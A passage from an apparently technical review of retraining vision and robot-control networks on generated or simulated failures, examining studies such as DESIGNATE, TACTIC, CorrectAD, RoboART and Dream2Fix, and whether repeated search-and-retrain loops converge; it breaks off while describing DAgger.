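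The policy from the original model succeeded in 46.0% of its 200 trials, and the policy from the repaired model in 76.5%. The gain was largest in a two-step task with a cup and a banana, where success rose from 14% to 62%. It was smallest when the robot had to put a pot on a stove, where success rose from 70% to 86%.

This is good evidence that a generator's errors can do harm outside the generator. However, the test compared only two policies, so the 200 trials per policy measure variation between object placements but not between training runs. The test also included no policy trained without the world model, so it does not show whether training in the original model helped at all.

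A separate simulated test included that comparison. A policy proposed four actions at a time, and the robot took one chosen using the world model's predictions. The success rate was 80.8% without a world model, 79.9% with the original Prophet and 83.1% with the repaired one. The original model's predictions therefore did not help choose actions. A larger add-on linked actions to outcomes even more accurately but produced less realistic video, and it was no better than the original model at choosing actions.

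*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies world models that predict success after actions that fail. This error creates real-only failures, which a search inside the model misses. If the robot drops a cup but the model still shows it in the gripper, the search won't find the drop.

Xu's group took successful demonstrations and altered the actions partway through, for instance by opening the gripper too early. They ran the altered actions in a simulator or on a physical arm to see what really happened. They then continued training the model on the failures and on altered runs that had still succeeded. For comparison, they continued training another copy of the model for the same amount on ordinary data.

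On 484 failing runs in simulation, the comparison model predicted success about 80% of the time, while four separately repaired models did so 30% to 43% of the time. On the physical arm, the researchers tested predictions for 30 failing attempts to move a cup. They counted a prediction as a false success if its final image was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. The model trained further on successful demonstrations alone produced 27 false successes, and the repaired model produced 10.

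Human raters also found fewer false successes after the repair. Three people judged the videos for the first 15 of these attempts without knowing which model had made them, and they counted 8 false successes before the repair and none after it. The image-distance measure gave different counts, 13 before and 6 after.

A model can also avoid false successes by predicting failure more often. In the main simulated test, the share of successful runs that the model wrongly predicted to fail rose from 31% to 38%, though the repaired model was still much better at telling success from failure. On another set of tasks, it predicted success for only 2.5% of failing runs, but it also predicted failure for 99% of successful ones.

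Better predictions didn't lead to better control in this study. Across four sets of simulated tasks, the robot's average success rate was 96.6% after the repair and 96.8% after the ordinary further training. In a simulated kitchen, one version of the repair reduced the number of times the robot opened a drawer from 28 to 17 out of 30 attempts. The world model in these tests also chooses the robot's actions, so changing its predictions can alter the controller as a side effect.

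Neither study tests the loop of searching for a controller's failures and retraining the controller on them. In both, the new training data corrected the generator's predictions, and any benefit to the controller was indirect. Both repairs relied on outcomes from runs in a simulator or on a physical robot. Neither study compares this approach with training a separate controller directly on the same runs, which might have been a simpler way to improve the controller.

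## Performance on real photographs after retraining

Tests on generated images tend to overstate how much a network improves after retraining on such images. *DILLEMA* (2025) uses a language model and a diffusion model to alter existing pictures. Retraining an image classifier on the altered pictures improved its accuracy by 52% on generated test images but by 20% on the original photographs. In a similar test with simulated street scenes, retraining raised a network's score by 7.9 points on generated images and 3.4 on the originals.

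*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) has the most thorough test on real photographs. Its method, DESIGNATE, searches for generated scenes that a vision network handles badly. Retraining on those scenes improved the network's performance on real photographs more than extra training on the old data or retraining on randomly generated scenes did. Retraining with TACTIC, which searches a generator's latent space, did no better than the extra training.

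### How DESIGNATE makes its images

The networks in this study segment images by assigning every pixel to a class such as car, road or building. The street network had been trained on 2,975 photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes from 50 European cities, most of them German.

DESIGNATE produces the label before the picture. The driving simulator AirSim places a car at a chosen position and angle on a virtual road and outputs a map with the class of every pixel in view. Pix2PixHD, a GAN also trained on Cityscapes, turns the map into a realistic street picture, and the map becomes the picture's label.

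A genetic algorithm chooses the position and angle. It keeps 12 settings at a time, combining and altering them over 100 generations. It favours pictures in which the network finds cars poorly and which differ from those already saved. Attaoui and colleagues measure that difference by comparing the features that a general image-recognition network extracts from each picture. They don't compare pixels, because turning the car slightly changes nearly every pixel but hardly changes the scene.

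The search never changes a latent code, so DESIGNATE's results are evidence about generated failures in general and only indirectly about latent-space search.

### Results on streets and on Mars

The study scores each street photograph by the overlap between the car pixels in the label and those the network predicts:

overlap = correct car pixels / (correct + wrongly marked + missed)

Suppose the label contains 1,000 car pixels. A network that finds 900 of them and also marks 100 road pixels as car scores 900/(900 + 100 + 100) = 0.82. One that finds 950 and wrongly marks 55 scores 0.90, and one that finds none scores 0.

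Attaoui and colleagues repeated the search and retraining ten times for each method, each time adding at most 900 images and training for 100 epochs. They tested on 500 Cityscapes photographs that the original network hadn't trained on. A second experiment used photographs of Martian terrain, 16,064 for training and 966 for testing. For its score, they averaged the overlap across classes such as soil, sand and bedrock. They left TACTIC out of the Mars experiment because it works by changing the weather in images.

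| Retraining data | Streets, median | Streets, lower quartile | Mars, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Old data only | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Random generated images | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| TACTIC | 0.84 | 0.69 | not tested |
| DESIGNATE, failures only, no diversity goal | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| DESIGNATE without the GAN | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| DESIGNATE | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

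On street photographs, random generated images account for 0.03 of the 0.08 improvement, and most of that 0.03 comes from training longer. The remaining 0.05 depends on how DESIGNATE chooses its images. DESIGNATE also had fewer images to add, about 720 per run on average. The worst cases improved most. The score that 95% of photographs exceed rose from 0 to 0.34 with DESIGNATE and stayed at 0 with every other method.

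Searching for failures without the diversity goal gave a median only 0.01 above that for random images, and a version that measured diversity by comparing pixels did no better than random. DESIGNATE's images were much more varied than the random ones, so variety alone might explain a good part of the 0.05 difference. The study didn't test this with a version that looks for varied scenes regardless of whether the network fails on them.

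The results only partly support Attaoui and colleagues' conclusion that plain simulator images are less effective for retraining than realistic ones made with the GAN. Removing the GAN lowered DESIGNATE's median from 0.90 to 0.86 on streets. On Mars, where the simulator was much cruder, the median fell from 0.53 to 0.46, just below extra training on the old data. But they also tested DeepJanus, a method that searches for pairs of similar scenes of which the network handles only one correctly, and it did no better with the GAN. On streets it reached 0.87 with plain simulator images and 0.86 with the GAN, and on Mars it reached 0.50 with both.

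On the Mars photographs, the median score rose, but the upper quartile fell from 0.77 in the original network to 0.69 after retraining with DESIGNATE, so fewer photographs got very good scores. Extra training on the old data lowered the upper quartile more, to 0.63, so the generated images probably weren't the cause. The average score rose by 0.04, less than half the rise in the median.

These differences are small compared with the variation between photographs. About 61% of the time, a street score drawn at random from the DESIGNATE networks would be higher than one drawn from the networks retrained on random images. The significance tests pool the scores of all ten networks on the same photographs, which makes the results look more certain than ten retraining runs can justify.

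The test photographs also come from the same collection as the training photographs, and the GAN learned to imitate that collection. The test images are new to the networks, but they show the same conditions as the training images, so this is not strictly a test on held-out conditions.

### A second look at the Mars results

*GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025), a follow-up to DESIGNATE, compares the Mars networks photograph by photograph, which suits the data better. Its figures for the methods shared by both papers are almost identical to DESIGNATE's, so it is best read as a new analysis rather than a replication.

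The follow-up also tests searches that don't need labels. One mirrors each image and checks whether the network's output is mirrored too. Another adds noise and checks whether the output changes. Retraining on the images these searches found gave medians of 0.49 to 0.50, compared with 0.49 for random images and 0.53 for DESIGNATE. Searches that compare the network's output with a correct label therefore seem to find better training images, at least on this task.

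The paper puts more weight on the worst photographs. The score that 95% of photographs exceed was 0.11 after retraining on random images and about 0.20 after retraining on images found by search. The paper argues that a rise of this size could remove most critical failures. But extra training on the old data alone raised the score from 0.01 to 0.17. Compared with that control, the score was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher after retraining on images found by search, and it was lower after retraining on random images.

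### TACTIC and the missing cars

TACTIC is closer to this report's method because it searches latent codes. Li, Pan and colleagues built it to find weather in which a network steers badly (*Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions*, 2021). Its generator splits a photograph into a content code, which should hold the road and objects, and a style code, which should hold the light and weather. TACTIC keeps the content and searches the styles. It starts from a random style, alters it slightly, and keeps the new version if it changes the network's steering more or activates its neurons in new ways. It stops after 100 attempts without improvement.

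Searching the latent space works very well for finding failures. Li and colleagues applied four rain styles to each of 5,614 road images. With searched styles, one network's steering changed by more than 20 degrees on about 3,480 of the resulting 22,456 images, compared with 45 with random styles. Li and colleagues left retraining to future work.

Attaoui and colleagues ran that retraining experiment on the segmentation network. They applied five kinds of weather to each of 220 Cityscapes photographs. After retraining, the median score on real photographs was 0.84, the same as after extra training on the old data.

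Part of the explanation is in the generated images. The network's median score was only 0.10 in rain and in daytime snow. Attaoui and colleagues looked at these images and found that the generator had erased the cars, while the labels still marked where they had been. Because of this label mismatch, a perfect network would find no cars and score 0.

In the other three conditions, the images still showed the cars, and the network's median scores were close to its 0.82 on ordinary photographs: 0.80 in sunshine, 0.90 at night and 0.80 on snowy nights. TACTIC's images were therefore mostly either mislabelled or fairly easy, and neither kind is much use for repairing the network.

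It is unclear whether the mislabelled images were in the retraining set. If they were, about 360 of the 900 added images had wrong labels. But in the paper's summary of all 1,100 TACTIC images, 95% of the scores are above 0.69, which is impossible if two fifths of the images scored no higher than 0.36. The summary must exclude most or all of the rain and daytime-snow images, and the retraining set may exclude them too.

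The 220 photographs came from the same 500 used for testing, so the TACTIC networks had trained on altered, labeled copies of nearly half the test photographs, which should have helped them. But Cityscapes contains daytime photographs in reasonable weather, so the test would not measure any improvement at night or in snow. The random images in the table come from AirSim and Pix2PixHD. Without a control that used random TACTIC styles, it is impossible to determine whether a poor result was due to the search or the generator.

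The same generator may be adequate for the task it was built for. If a parked car vanishes from a picture, the correct steering angle often stays the same, but the segmentation label becomes wrong. Li and colleagues checked realism with 34 people, who couldn't tell TACTIC's images from real ones in 44% of pairs. The participants judged whether a scene looked real and what the weather was, but didn't check whether every car was still there.

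### The realism filter

Pix2PixHD can also leave out a car that the map contains. Attaoui and colleagues try to catch this by running the network on two versions of each street scene, the plain AirSim image and the GAN's more realistic picture. The network was trained on photographs, so it should normally do better on the GAN's picture. If it scores more than 0.1 worse there, they assume the GAN drew the scene wrongly and discard the picture. They chose the threshold after inspecting 1,000 random pairs.

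Suppose the network scores 0.80 on the AirSim image and 0.10 on the GAN's picture, so the filter discards the picture. This is right if the GAN erased the car. But the GAN may have drawn the car in deep shade, where a real camera would also record it poorly and the network misses it. In that case, the filter has discarded the kind of failure that can't appear in plain simulator images.

Under this rule, DESIGNATE keeps a picture on which the network scores 0.30 only if the network scored 0.40 or less on the AirSim version. Every serious failure it keeps on streets is therefore also a failure in the plain simulator. The GAN can remove failures caused by AirSim's artificial look, and it makes the training images more like photographs, but it can't add new failures.

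The filter can also let some bad pictures through. If a car is so far away that the network misses it in the AirSim image, and the GAN then erases it, both versions score 0 and the filter accepts the picture. Attaoui and colleagues note that distant cars disappear when the GAN redraws a scene. At least a quarter of DESIGNATE's street pictures scored 0, and it would be useful to know how many of them contain a visible car. A person could easily check this, and could easily check the rejected pictures too.

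They argue that the filter must be working because retraining improved the scores on real photographs. This is weak evidence, because retraining on plain simulator images, which involves no GAN and so no filter, also improved the scores on real street photographs. For the Mars task they didn't use the filter, because they found no GAN images that were less realistic than the simulator's own.

### From segmentation to driving plans

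Better segmentation doesn't necessarily mean better driving. The overlap score for cars can rise because a parked car is outlined more accurately, which may make no difference to a vehicle's path, and it doesn't count a missed pedestrian, which could cause a crash. *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to control by retraining networks that plan a car's path from camera images. It tests them on nuScenes, a set of real recordings from six cameras.

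A failure here is a planned path that would hit something in the recording. For each failure in the training recordings, a vision-language model classifies the cause as objects, background or weather and generates a text query for similar scenes, such as dimly lit roads with unclear markings. The system finds training scenes that match the query, and a diffusion model called DriveSora generates new videos from the positions of the roads and vehicles in those scenes. The planner trains on the old and new data, and the cycle repeats. The system uses text descriptions to target failures and doesn't search the generator for images on which the planner fails.

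The experimental controls are good. The table gives results for the planner UniAD, which had a collision rate of 0.31% and an average path error of 1.03 metres before retraining.

| Added training data | Collision rate | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Random copies of old scenes | 0.35% | 1.09 m |
| Generated scenes, not matched to failures | 0.31% | 1.06 m |
| Existing scenes matched to failures | 0.29% | 1.03 m |
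| Generated scenes matched to failures | 0.19% | 0.98 m |

The collision rate changed meaningfully only when targeting was combined with new generated videos. Generated videos without targeting did not change it, and targeting without new videos barely did. This fits the DESIGNATE results, where random generated images also added little.

The choice of generator also affected the collision rate, which was 0.27% and 0.23% with two other video generators in place of DriveSora. The generators' ranking matches how well an object detector could find the requested vehicles in their videos, a rough test of label mismatch. Three generators are too few to establish a pattern, and they also differ in overall video quality.

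The collision counts are small, though. UniAD failed in 22 cases on the test recordings before retraining and in 14 afterwards, a reduction of 36%. The paper's claim that the system corrects 62.5% of failures is hard to reconcile with those numbers. A second planner, VAD, reduced its collision rate only from 0.22% to 0.20%, although its path error fell by 14%.

DriveSora takes its layouts from existing training scenes, so its new videos can change the weather or the look of a street but cannot show an arrangement of traffic that nobody recorded. Luo and colleagues raise the same objection to SimScale and World Engine, which also build their training scenes from existing driving logs. Their own method inserts new road users for this reason.

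The nuScenes test is also open-loop, because the recording continues the same way whatever the planner decides. About 74% of the recordings involve driving straight ahead, which makes many of them easy. Ma and Zhou's group also report that retraining raised another planner's overall driving score on NAVSIM from 83.8 to 84.7 out of 100. They call NAVSIM a closed-loop benchmark, but it plays out each plan for a few seconds against traffic that doesn't react, without giving the planner new camera images.

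## Performance on physical robots after retraining

Tests on physical robots are closed-loop, unlike tests on stored photographs or recordings. But people have to set up every scene, run the robot and reset it, so a typical study has only tens of trials per condition and few control groups. Of the four main systems below, two use an image or video generator and two use a simulator, but none searches a generator's latent codes.

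### Generated images as a guide to collecting real data

Engineers can use generated failures only to predict which conditions will cause trouble, then train on real demonstrations that people collect in those conditions. This keeps generator artifacts and label mismatches out of the training data. At worst, a misleading image leads people to collect demonstrations that the controller didn't need.

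*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboART, a system of this kind built at Google DeepMind. The robot arm picks up objects from a table, using one camera overhead and another on its wrist. The researchers trained two controllers on more than 3,000 demonstrations, all with the same lighting and pink table surface. The hybrid controller switches between moving to a planned waypoint and producing short sequences of joint positions, while the simpler one only produces joint positions. Each succeeded in about 65% of 30 ordinary trials.

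The researchers then chose twelve changes to the scene: red, green or blue lighting, a red, green or blue table surface, a black or white trash can, a laptop, a candle, a person close to the table, and a different table height. RoboART predicts the success rate under each change.

1. Take camera images from the start of ordinary runs that the controller didn't train on.
2. Use Imagen 3, an image generator, to edit them according to a text instruction, such as turning the pink surface blue. The generator makes four versions of each image, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects all four.
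3. Run 100 edited images through the controller's network and record its internal features, the numbers from which it computes the arm's motion.
4. Measure how far these features are from those of the most similar ordinary images, and flag every edited image whose distance exceeds a threshold.
5. Subtract the flagged share from 1 to get the predicted success rate.

The distance between two feature vectors a and b is

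d = 1 − (a · b)/(‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 0 when they point in the same direction. The anomaly score is the average distance to the k nearest ordinary images. The threshold is set so that about 35% of ordinary images exceed it, because the controller fails in about 35% of ordinary trials. If 80 of the 100 blue-light images exceed the same threshold, the predicted success rate under blue light is 20%.

This procedure never checks whether the controller's motion is correct. It relies on failures becoming more common as images become less familiar, which was only partly true on the taxiing task.

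To test the predictions, Majumdar's group ran each controller at least 20 times under each change, for more than 500 physical trials. The mean gap between predicted and real success was 0.10 for the hybrid controller and 0.19 for the simpler one. The predicted ranking of the twelve conditions was also close to the real one, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7. RoboART correctly predicted that a different table height would harm the hybrid controller much more than a person nearby would. Changing the height by a few centimetres cut its success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference.

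With 20 trials, chance alone would make the measured success rate differ from the true rate by an average of at most about 0.09, so the gap of 0.10 is about the smallest this test could detect. The gap of 0.19 is about twice as large, though Majumdar and colleagues describe it as roughly within the noise.

The predictions also depend on k and the number of ordinary images used for comparison. The group used different settings for the two controllers, and both were among the best they tried on the same physical trials. Other settings gave gaps of up to 0.23 and 0.25. A team that wants to avoid physical trials in changed conditions couldn't tune the settings this way.

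The editing may not be the main source of error. When the group applied the anomaly score to real images from the changed scenes, the gaps were 0.20 and 0.21, no better than with edited images. This comparison is noisy because they had only about 20 real images per condition, and they had to adjust the simpler controller's threshold after it flagged most of those images. But it suggests that more realistic edits alone wouldn't improve the predictions much.

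### Retraining on 300 real demonstrations

Majumdar's group retrained only the hybrid controller. They collected about 100 demonstrations, roughly an hour of data, in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions: blue lighting, a changed table height and a blue surface. They then continued training for 20,000 steps, with 80% old data and 20% new in each batch. This was more than twice the share of new data that simple pooling would have given.

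Success in the three conditions rose two- to sevenfold. It also rose two- to fivefold under red and green lighting and on red and green surfaces, for which the group had collected no new data. Performance showed no sign of forgetting in ordinary conditions, where it also improved. The group didn't retest the scenes with added objects or a person.

These multiples make the gains sound more precise than they are. A sevenfold gain is possible only from a starting success rate of about 14% or less, where one trial can change the multiple a lot. For example, a rise from 2 successes in 20 to 14 in 20 is sevenfold, but with one more success before retraining, it would be less than fivefold.

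The experiment had no control trained on data from randomly chosen conditions. All the original demonstrations had one kind of lighting and one surface colour, so adding almost any new colour might have taught the network to depend less on colour. The gains under red and green light fit that explanation. The group could have tested it by training another copy on 300 demonstrations from three random conditions. A third copy, trained on 300 more demonstrations under the original conditions, would have measured the effect of extra data and training alone.

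In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in simulation. They gave robot-arm controllers either 20 or 100 new demonstrations. One method divided the demonstrations equally among factors such as lighting and table height. Another used them all for the factor with the lowest success rate. Averaged over five tasks, the success rate with 20 demonstrations was 50.8% when all went to the worst factor and 48.1% when they were divided equally. With 100, the rates were 58.5% and 55.4%.

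The advantage averaged only about 3 points and varied widely between tasks. With 100 demonstrations, choosing the worst factor was 26.5 points better on one version of a task in which the robot pulls a cube with a tool, but 16 points worse on another version.

The worst factor isn't always the one where more data helps most. Suppose 100 demonstrations would raise success from 10% to 12% under one change, but from 50% to 65% under another. The second is the better use of the budget if both changes are equally common. Zha and colleagues estimate these gains by retraining on different amounts of the data they already have for each factor, then fitting the curve

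success = 1 − aNᵇ

where N is the number of demonstrations, a is positive and b is negative. They spend the new demonstrations where the curve predicts the largest gain. This gave an average success rate of 66.9% with 100 demonstrations, well above both simpler methods. RoboART ranks conditions by predicted success alone, so it could send people to collect data where it would do little good.

RoboART has other limits. It edits only the first images of a run, so it can miss problems that develop as the arm moves. Edits that change the lighting don't change the shadows. The generator edits the overhead and wrist images separately, so a new object may have a different shape in each. The method can't cover changes that the cameras don't record, such as a heavier object. People chose the twelve conditions once and did not run a second round to look for weaknesses in the retrained controller.

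Engineers can also find weak conditions without generated images by choosing physical trials carefully. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) fit a statistical model to the results so far, then use it to select the object position, table height and camera view expected to reveal most about the untested combinations. In an evaluation based on 2,331 physical trials, this typically saved 20 to 40 trials out of a budget of 100 compared with random testing. A guide like RoboART therefore has to be cheaper or more accurate than well-planned physical testing, not just than testing every condition.

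### Training on synthesized data instead

Three other systems train on synthesized data and then test the result on a physical robot. *VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) retrains the whole controller. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) retrains the part of the controller that predicts what an action will do. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) leaves the controller unchanged and uses its Dream2Fix method to train a separate model that corrects the controller's failures.

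| System | Source of failures | Physical trials | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAMotor | Simulated scenes | 80 per controller | Controller before retraining | 46 successes, against 0 |
| Fail2Progress | A failure on the robot, varied in simulation | 10 per method and number of objects | Two other ways to choose the variations | About 80% success, higher than both |
| Dream2Fix | Successful real runs, altered in a video generator | 50 per setting | Corrections from a general-purpose model | 46% of failures recovered, against 36%; 40% against 30% in a second setting |

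VLAMotor has the largest gain but also the weakest baseline. It works with vision-language-action models, which compute a robot's motion from camera images and a written instruction. It draws random simulated scenes and, much like RoboART, uses distances between the model's internal features to select those that the training data seems to cover poorly. It then removes scenes that are too similar to one another.

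On two of the models, 90.4% of the selected scenes caused a failure, compared with 83.6% of scenes from the random generator alone. Failures were already so common that there was little room for selection to increase them. Selection mainly added variety, raising a measure of how many different motions the tests covered from 64% to 83%.

A language-model agent then tries to complete each failed task by describing what went wrong and combining some of 16 predefined skills, such as locating the object again or retrying the grasp. The simulator carries out the plan and checks whether the task succeeds. Successful runs become training data, and after a failure the agent receives a description of the new error and tries again. This check protects strongly against wrong labels, because every added run has completed its task, at least in the simulator.

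Liao and colleagues tested the original and retrained versions of one model, π0.5, on a physical Franka arm in 80 scenes arranged to match new simulated ones. The original model failed in all 80. The retrained model picked up the object in 15 of 20 trials, moved one object to another in 13 of 20, placed one on top of another in 10 of 20, and placed one inside another in 8 of 20. In simulation, three models including π0.5 passed 92 of 1,200 tests before retraining and 683 of 1,200 newly generated tests afterwards.

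Training in simulation clearly changed what the physical robot could do. But a model that fails every attempt to pick up an object may be unsuited to this robot or camera arrangement, and training on almost any successful runs from the matching simulator might have helped. When Boeing's taxiing network failed often, broader sampling accounted for most of the improvement. VLAMotor's evaluation has no comparable control, such as a copy retrained on the same number of successful runs from random scenes. It also omits the number of repaired runs and the mixing share, and has no physical test on ordinary scenes to check for forgetting.

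### Starting from a failure on the robot

Fail2Progress has better experimental controls, but mostly in simulation. Its robot, an arm on a mobile base, plans with a learned model that predicts how each skill will change the relations between objects. In one failure, the robot's plan didn't account for capsules moving with the cup that held them. The model receives a three-dimensional point cloud instead of an ordinary image, so the study is more informative about learning from failures than about camera images.

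When a prediction is wrong, the robot rebuilds the scene in a simulator and repeats the action there. If the simulated outcome matches the real one, the error came from the learned model, and simulated examples can help correct it. If the outcomes differ, the method doesn't use the failure for training. A similar check would be useful before retraining on an image generator's output.

The method then searches for 20 variations of the failed scene. They must preserve the relations between objects at the start of the failure, such as the capsules being inside the cup. All 20 candidates move together. The update for candidate sᵢ is

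Φ(sᵢ) = (1/M) Σⱼ [k(sⱼ, sᵢ) ∇ ln P(sⱼ) + ∇k(sⱼ, sᵢ)]

where M is 20, P(sⱼ) is the probability that scene sⱼ has the required relations, k is a similarity that grows as two scenes get closer, and the gradients are with respect to sⱼ. The first term moves candidates toward scenes that match the failure, and the second pushes them apart. A second search of the same kind chooses actions whose outcomes the model is unsure about. The same rule could help a latent-space search avoid collecting hundreds of near-copies.

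In simulation, with 300 trials per method, fine-tuning on these 20 examples raised one planning model's success rate from 11% to 86%. Adding 20 general examples to the original 40,000 gave 13%, and adding 2,000 gave 16%. Comparison with these two controls exaggerates the benefit of targeting, because 20 examples among 40,000 have almost no influence on training, whereas the fine-tuning made 200 passes over its data.

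Other controls are closer to a fair comparison. Fine-tuning on randomly varied scenes, with the action held constant, gave 48%. Two simpler searches with the same aim gave 45% and 53%. Fail2Progress was more than 30 points better than all three, which is good evidence that the choice of examples mattered.

On the physical robot, Huang and colleagues compared Fail2Progress only with the two simpler searches. They didn't run the original model or the version trained on randomly varied scenes, so the physical results can't measure the overall gain from retraining. Ten trials are also very few, since a method that succeeds in 8 of them could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

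### Recovery without retraining the controller

Dream2Fix lets the controller fail and then tries to correct the attempt. If the controller succeeds in a share s of runs and the correction rescues a share r of the others, the overall success rate is

s + (1 − s)r

If the first attempt succeeds in 60% of runs (s = 0.6) and a retry succeeds after 40% of failures (r = 0.4), the overall success rate is 0.76. Retrying doesn't improve the controller itself, which still fails on its first attempt in 40% of runs. This may be acceptable for a robot arm that can try again after missing a cup, but not for an aircraft that can't try again after leaving the runway.

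To make training data, Li and Lei's group take successful real runs and alter the actions around the moment the gripper opens or closes. They may delay the grip, weaken it, leave the gripper open or shift the hand sideways. A world model then generates video of the altered run. The alteration also provides the label, since a hand shifted two steps to the right needs to move two steps to the left.

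The label is wrong if the video doesn't show the shift, so the group filters the videos and discards 41.9%. One filter estimates the hand's movement from the video and compares it with the movement given to the world model as input. The average gap was 0.015 for generated failures and 0.008 for real successful runs, so actions and images matched less closely in the generated videos.

Unlike Dream2Fix, *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches its world model's latent codes. It adjusts the starting noise until the video shows a failure such as a spill, and penalizes noise that would make the video implausible. This search can find ways for an unaltered action to go wrong.

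Li and Lei's group fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, on more than 120,000 generated examples to diagnose a failure and propose a correction. They tested it on generated videos and on 100 real recordings. Their measure of correction accuracy gives partial credit for identifying the type and stage of the failure and for a nearly correct adjustment.

| Measure | Generated videos | Real recordings |
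|---|---|---|
| Correction accuracy before fine-tuning | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Correction accuracy after fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Success or failure identified before fine-tuning | 57% | 93% |
| Success or failure identified after fine-tuning | 95% | 82% |

Correction accuracy rose by 0.67 on generated videos but by only 0.29 on real recordings. The model also became worse at distinguishing real failures from successes. That drop is hard to interpret because the group collected the real recordings as a set of failures, so a model that usually predicts failure would score well on them.

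On a physical Franka arm, the proposed corrections rescued 46% of failures like those in the real recordings, compared with 36% for corrections from Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model. For failures by OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, the rates were 40% and 30%. Each rate comes from 50 runs, so both differences amount to five runs and could easily be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues, by comparison, tested each of their policies in 200 physical trials.

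The robot test also left out two useful baselines, Qwen3-VL-8B before fine-tuning and a plain second attempt by OpenVLA. Without them, it isn't clear how many of the recoveries depended on the generated failures. Li and colleagues save the recovered runs for later training, which could improve the controller itself, but they don't report retraining OpenVLA on them.

A module that only detects failures doesn't need a correction for each one, so its training data is easier to label. In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) copy the motion from a recorded failure into a scene from a successful run and generate video of the result. They label each video by the failure it shows, which differed from the one they intended in 6 of the 75 clips they used.

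One detector was trained on 66 real runs and a second on the same runs plus the 75 clips. On recordings from a separate session with the robot, the second detector caught 33 of 36 failures, compared with 28 for the first. It also raised no false alarms in 41 successful runs, while the first raised an alarm in five. Neither detector was used to stop or correct a moving robot in this test.

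## Whether repeated search and retraining converges

Most of the repairs described so far used only one round of search and retraining. On the taxiing task, four fifths of the unsafe set remained after one round. Whether more rounds would remove the rest depends partly on what it means for the process to converge.

### Four meanings of convergence

Engineers could say the loop has converged when the search finds no more failures, when the failure rate on generated images levels off, when retraining no longer changes the network, or when the failure rate with a real camera stops falling. Any of these can happen without the others.

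A search may find no failures simply because it is weak. If it starts from old failures and takes small steps, it can find nothing once retraining has fixed that part of the latent space, even if there are failures elsewhere. The failure rate on generated images can level off while the network keeps changing, because each round may fix some images and break about as many others. The network can also stop changing because failures make up too little of the training data to affect it. The real failure rate can stop falling long before the rate on generated images does, if the remaining failures on generated images come from artifacts.

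The real failure rate is what matters for safety, and it is the hardest to measure. In a rare comparison, Luo and colleagues trained the driving model ReCogDrive for five rounds on fixed images, then for two more rounds in which the model drove in simulation and an expert corrected it. The last two rounds raised the share of simulated runs in which the car got safely past a pedestrian from 42.9% to 85.9%.

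Luo's group then tested three versions of the model in a full-size car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original model passed safely in 1 of 5 trials, the model from the first five rounds in 4 of 5, and the final model, after seven rounds, in 2 of 5. Five trials are too few to rank the models, but their plans on camera images recorded at the track followed the same pattern. Of these plans, 78.1% were collision-free for the original model, 98.9% after five rounds and 64.5% after seven. The group suggest that the last two rounds put too much weight on the next waypoint and too little on the rest of the plan, a problem that did not show up in the simulator.

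### When a counterexample-guided loop must end

Dreossi and colleagues took their search-and-retrain loop from program synthesis, where some versions of the loop are certain to end. Jha and Seshia (2015) analyse these loops in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*. A learner proposes programs to a checker, and each new program must be correct on every counterexample the checker has found so far.

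This loop must end if there are finitely many candidate programs. For example, the candidates might be ten steering rules that differ only in how strongly they correct an error, with gains of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After each failed check, the learner stores a counterexample that rules out at least the rule it just proposed, so it can't propose that rule again. After at most ten checks, the learner has either found a safe rule or ruled out all ten.

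If the controller's gain can be any number, the search and retraining loop may never end. Suppose only gains of 1 or more are safe, and each counterexample rules out the current gain and every gain below it. A learner could propose 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, each consistent with the counterexamples so far, and never reach 1.

A loop that is guaranteed to end can still take a long time. Jha and Seshia prove that it needs at least as many counterexamples as the teaching dimension, which is the number of labelled examples a teacher who knows the right program would need to single it out.

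Retraining a neural network meets none of the conditions for this guarantee. A computer stores each weight with limited precision, so the number of possible networks is technically finite, but even 1,000 weights of 32 bits each allow 2³²⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Jha and Seshia also assume that the checker's answers are always correct, but a search can miss failures, and a label mismatch can make a correct estimate look like a failure. Training minimises an average loss, so the network doesn't have to get every old failure right. Forgetting can bring back an error that an earlier round removed, and the loop can then repeat without converging.

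A proof covering every latent code, like the one Katz and colleagues built for the taxiing network, would make the check exact for the generator's images. The proof would apply to real camera images only under an assumption like the one Ma and colleagues make, that every real image has a latent code that closely reproduces it.

The checker also has to report why a failure happened. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes 123 rounds in which a coding agent tried to fix a robot's failures. In one task, the robot had to find condiments that were out of view, but its vision system detected look-alikes with high confidence. The agent first tried to re-rank these false detections. After the researchers changed the evaluator to report that no camera could see the target, the agent asked for a model that would choose new viewpoints. A latent-space search that reports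 only a large prediction error has a similar weakness, because either the network or the label could be wrong.

### What DAgger guarantees

DAgger (dataset aggregation) has a guarantee that doesn't require a finite set of candidates. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presents it as a way to train a controller to imitate an expert. The first round uses the expert's own runs, and each later round works as follows.

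1. Run the current controller and record the situations it gets into.
2. Ask the expert for the correct command in each situation.
3. Add these examples to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Train the next controller on the combined data.

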